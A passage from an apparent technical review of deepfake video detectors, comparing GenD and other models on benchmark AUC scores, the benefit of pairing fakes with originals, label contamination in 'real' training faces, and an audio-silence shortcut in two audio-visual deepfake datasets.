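|---|---|---|---|
| ForensicsAdapter | 0.802 | 0.917 | 0.884 |
| Effort | 0.794 | 0.922 | 0.885 |
| GenD with CLIP | 0.863 | 0.931 | 0.912 |
| GenD with DINOv3 | 0.857 | 0.940 | 0.916 |

When both use the CLIP encoder, GenD is 6.9 points ahead of Effort on the four collections but only 0.9 points ahead on the other ten, which GenD's developers had not used at all. Three of the four date from 2024 or 2025, so GenD may simply be better at newer forgeries.

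GenD's developers also tested whether it helps to train on fakes paired with their originals. They drew 20 subsets of FaceForensics++ in which every fake had its own original among the real videos, and 20 of the same size in which none did. Detectors trained on the paired subsets had a mean AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.853 for the unpaired ones. On Celeb-DF the scores were 0.915 and 0.810. A detector trained without pairs can memorise which people or backgrounds go with which label. Pairing puts the same people and backgrounds under both labels, so the detector has to find the traces of forgery.

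A detector trained on DeepSpeak 2, a dataset from 2025, did well on that dataset's own test set but worse on many older datasets than a detector trained on the older FaceForensics++. The developers attribute this to the variety of the older data, but by their own count FaceForensics++ has four forgery methods and DeepSpeak 2 has six. They compared only three training sets, so it is hard to tell which property made the difference.

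### How much weak labels would have to add

A method that adds weakly labelled faces to GenD should improve it by more than the chance variation between training runs. GenD's developers trained each version five times, and with CLIP, the AUC on a single collection typically had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85 points. A gain on one collection should therefore exceed about twice that, or 1.7 points, before anyone relies on it. For an average over five collections, the threshold is about 0.8 points if the variations are independent.

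Pairing fakes with their originals added 4.7 points to GenD without extra labels. Pseudo-labels added about as much to DPGNet on its five collections once it had the text anchors. Faces gathered online rarely come with their originals, so adding them could bring back the shortcuts that pairing prevents.

When limited to flagging 1% of real videos, GenD with CLIP still catches only 49% of the fakes on average, barely more than Effort's 48%, and only 11% on DeepSpeak 2. Weak labels might help most on collections like DeepSpeak 2. Testing this fairly would mean training the same encoder on the same paired videos, with and without the extra weakly labelled faces.

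### "Real" faces that are forged or filtered

RealForensics, self-blending and one-class detectors all assume that the faces they treat as real are real. This is a safe assumption for LRW, which dates from 2016, before face-swapping software was common. It is less safe for talking faces collected today, because some of them may be fake.

These methods use so many real faces that even a small percentage of forgeries among them would matter. Each training batch in the second stage of RealForensics has 256 real clips and 32 fakes. If 2% of the "real" clips were forged, a batch would contain about 5 forgeries labelled "real", or 14% of all its forgeries. Old recordings avoid this problem, but they don't show what current phones and apps do to a genuine face.

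It is also unclear whether a filtered face should count as real. GenD's developers looked through the 300 worst errors among about 60,000 test videos. Some were DFDC videos labelled "real" that had cartoon-like effects, and GenD gave four of them scores between 0.88 and 0.996. These are errors only if "fake" means a swapped face rather than any visible alteration. A one-class detector has the same problem with any harmless filter missing from its training faces.

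GenD also made errors unrelated to the labels. It often misclassified the faces of Black and Asian people and people with glasses, which its developers attribute partly to a lack of diversity in the training data.

### A shortcut in correctly labelled data

Correct labels don't guarantee that a detector learns to recognise forgeries. In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) found that the fakes in two widely used collections, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, begin with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, while the real videos begin with background noise. Ranking videos by the length of the opening silence alone gave an AUC of 0.984 on FakeAVCeleb and 0.982 on AV-Deepfake1M. After the team trimmed the silence, the same ranking scored 0.548 and 0.506, close to guessing. They suspect the silence was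 there because the forged soundtracks were slightly shorter than the footage.

To see what this does to training, they built two detectors on the same pretrained features for sound and picture. The supervised one trains on real and fake videos from AV-Deepfake1M. The other, AVH-Align, trains on 45,000 real videos only. It learns to match each frame with its own sound among the 30 frames around it, and treats a poor match as a sign of forgery. The figures are AUC:

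| Test videos | Supervised | Real videos only |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Deepfake1M | 1.000 | 0.859 |
| AV-Deepfake1M, trimmed | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| FakeAVCeleb | 0.775 | 0.946 |
| FakeAVCeleb, trimmed | 0.708 | 0.946 |

The supervised detector looks perfect until the silence is removed, and then it does no better than the detector trained only on real videos. In the examples that Smeu and colleagues plot frame by frame, the supervised detector always marks the first frame as fake and gives the altered words a much lower score. On FakeAVCeleb, the real-only detector is far ahead. But training only on real videos doesn't ensure a good detector. AVAD, an older detector of this kind, scored only 0.543 on AV-Deepfake1M.

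Pairing would not have prevented the problem, because the silence appears only after the video is forged. The remedy is to look for such differences and remove them, but this works only for the ones people notice.

The silence may also have affected the methods that search for forged seconds using only labels for whole videos. Under multiple-instance learning, one suspicious moment is enough to classify a video as fake, and almost every fake in AV-Deepfake1M opens with a silence that can serve as that moment. A detector that used the sound could therefore classify the videos almost perfectly without learning to find the altered words.
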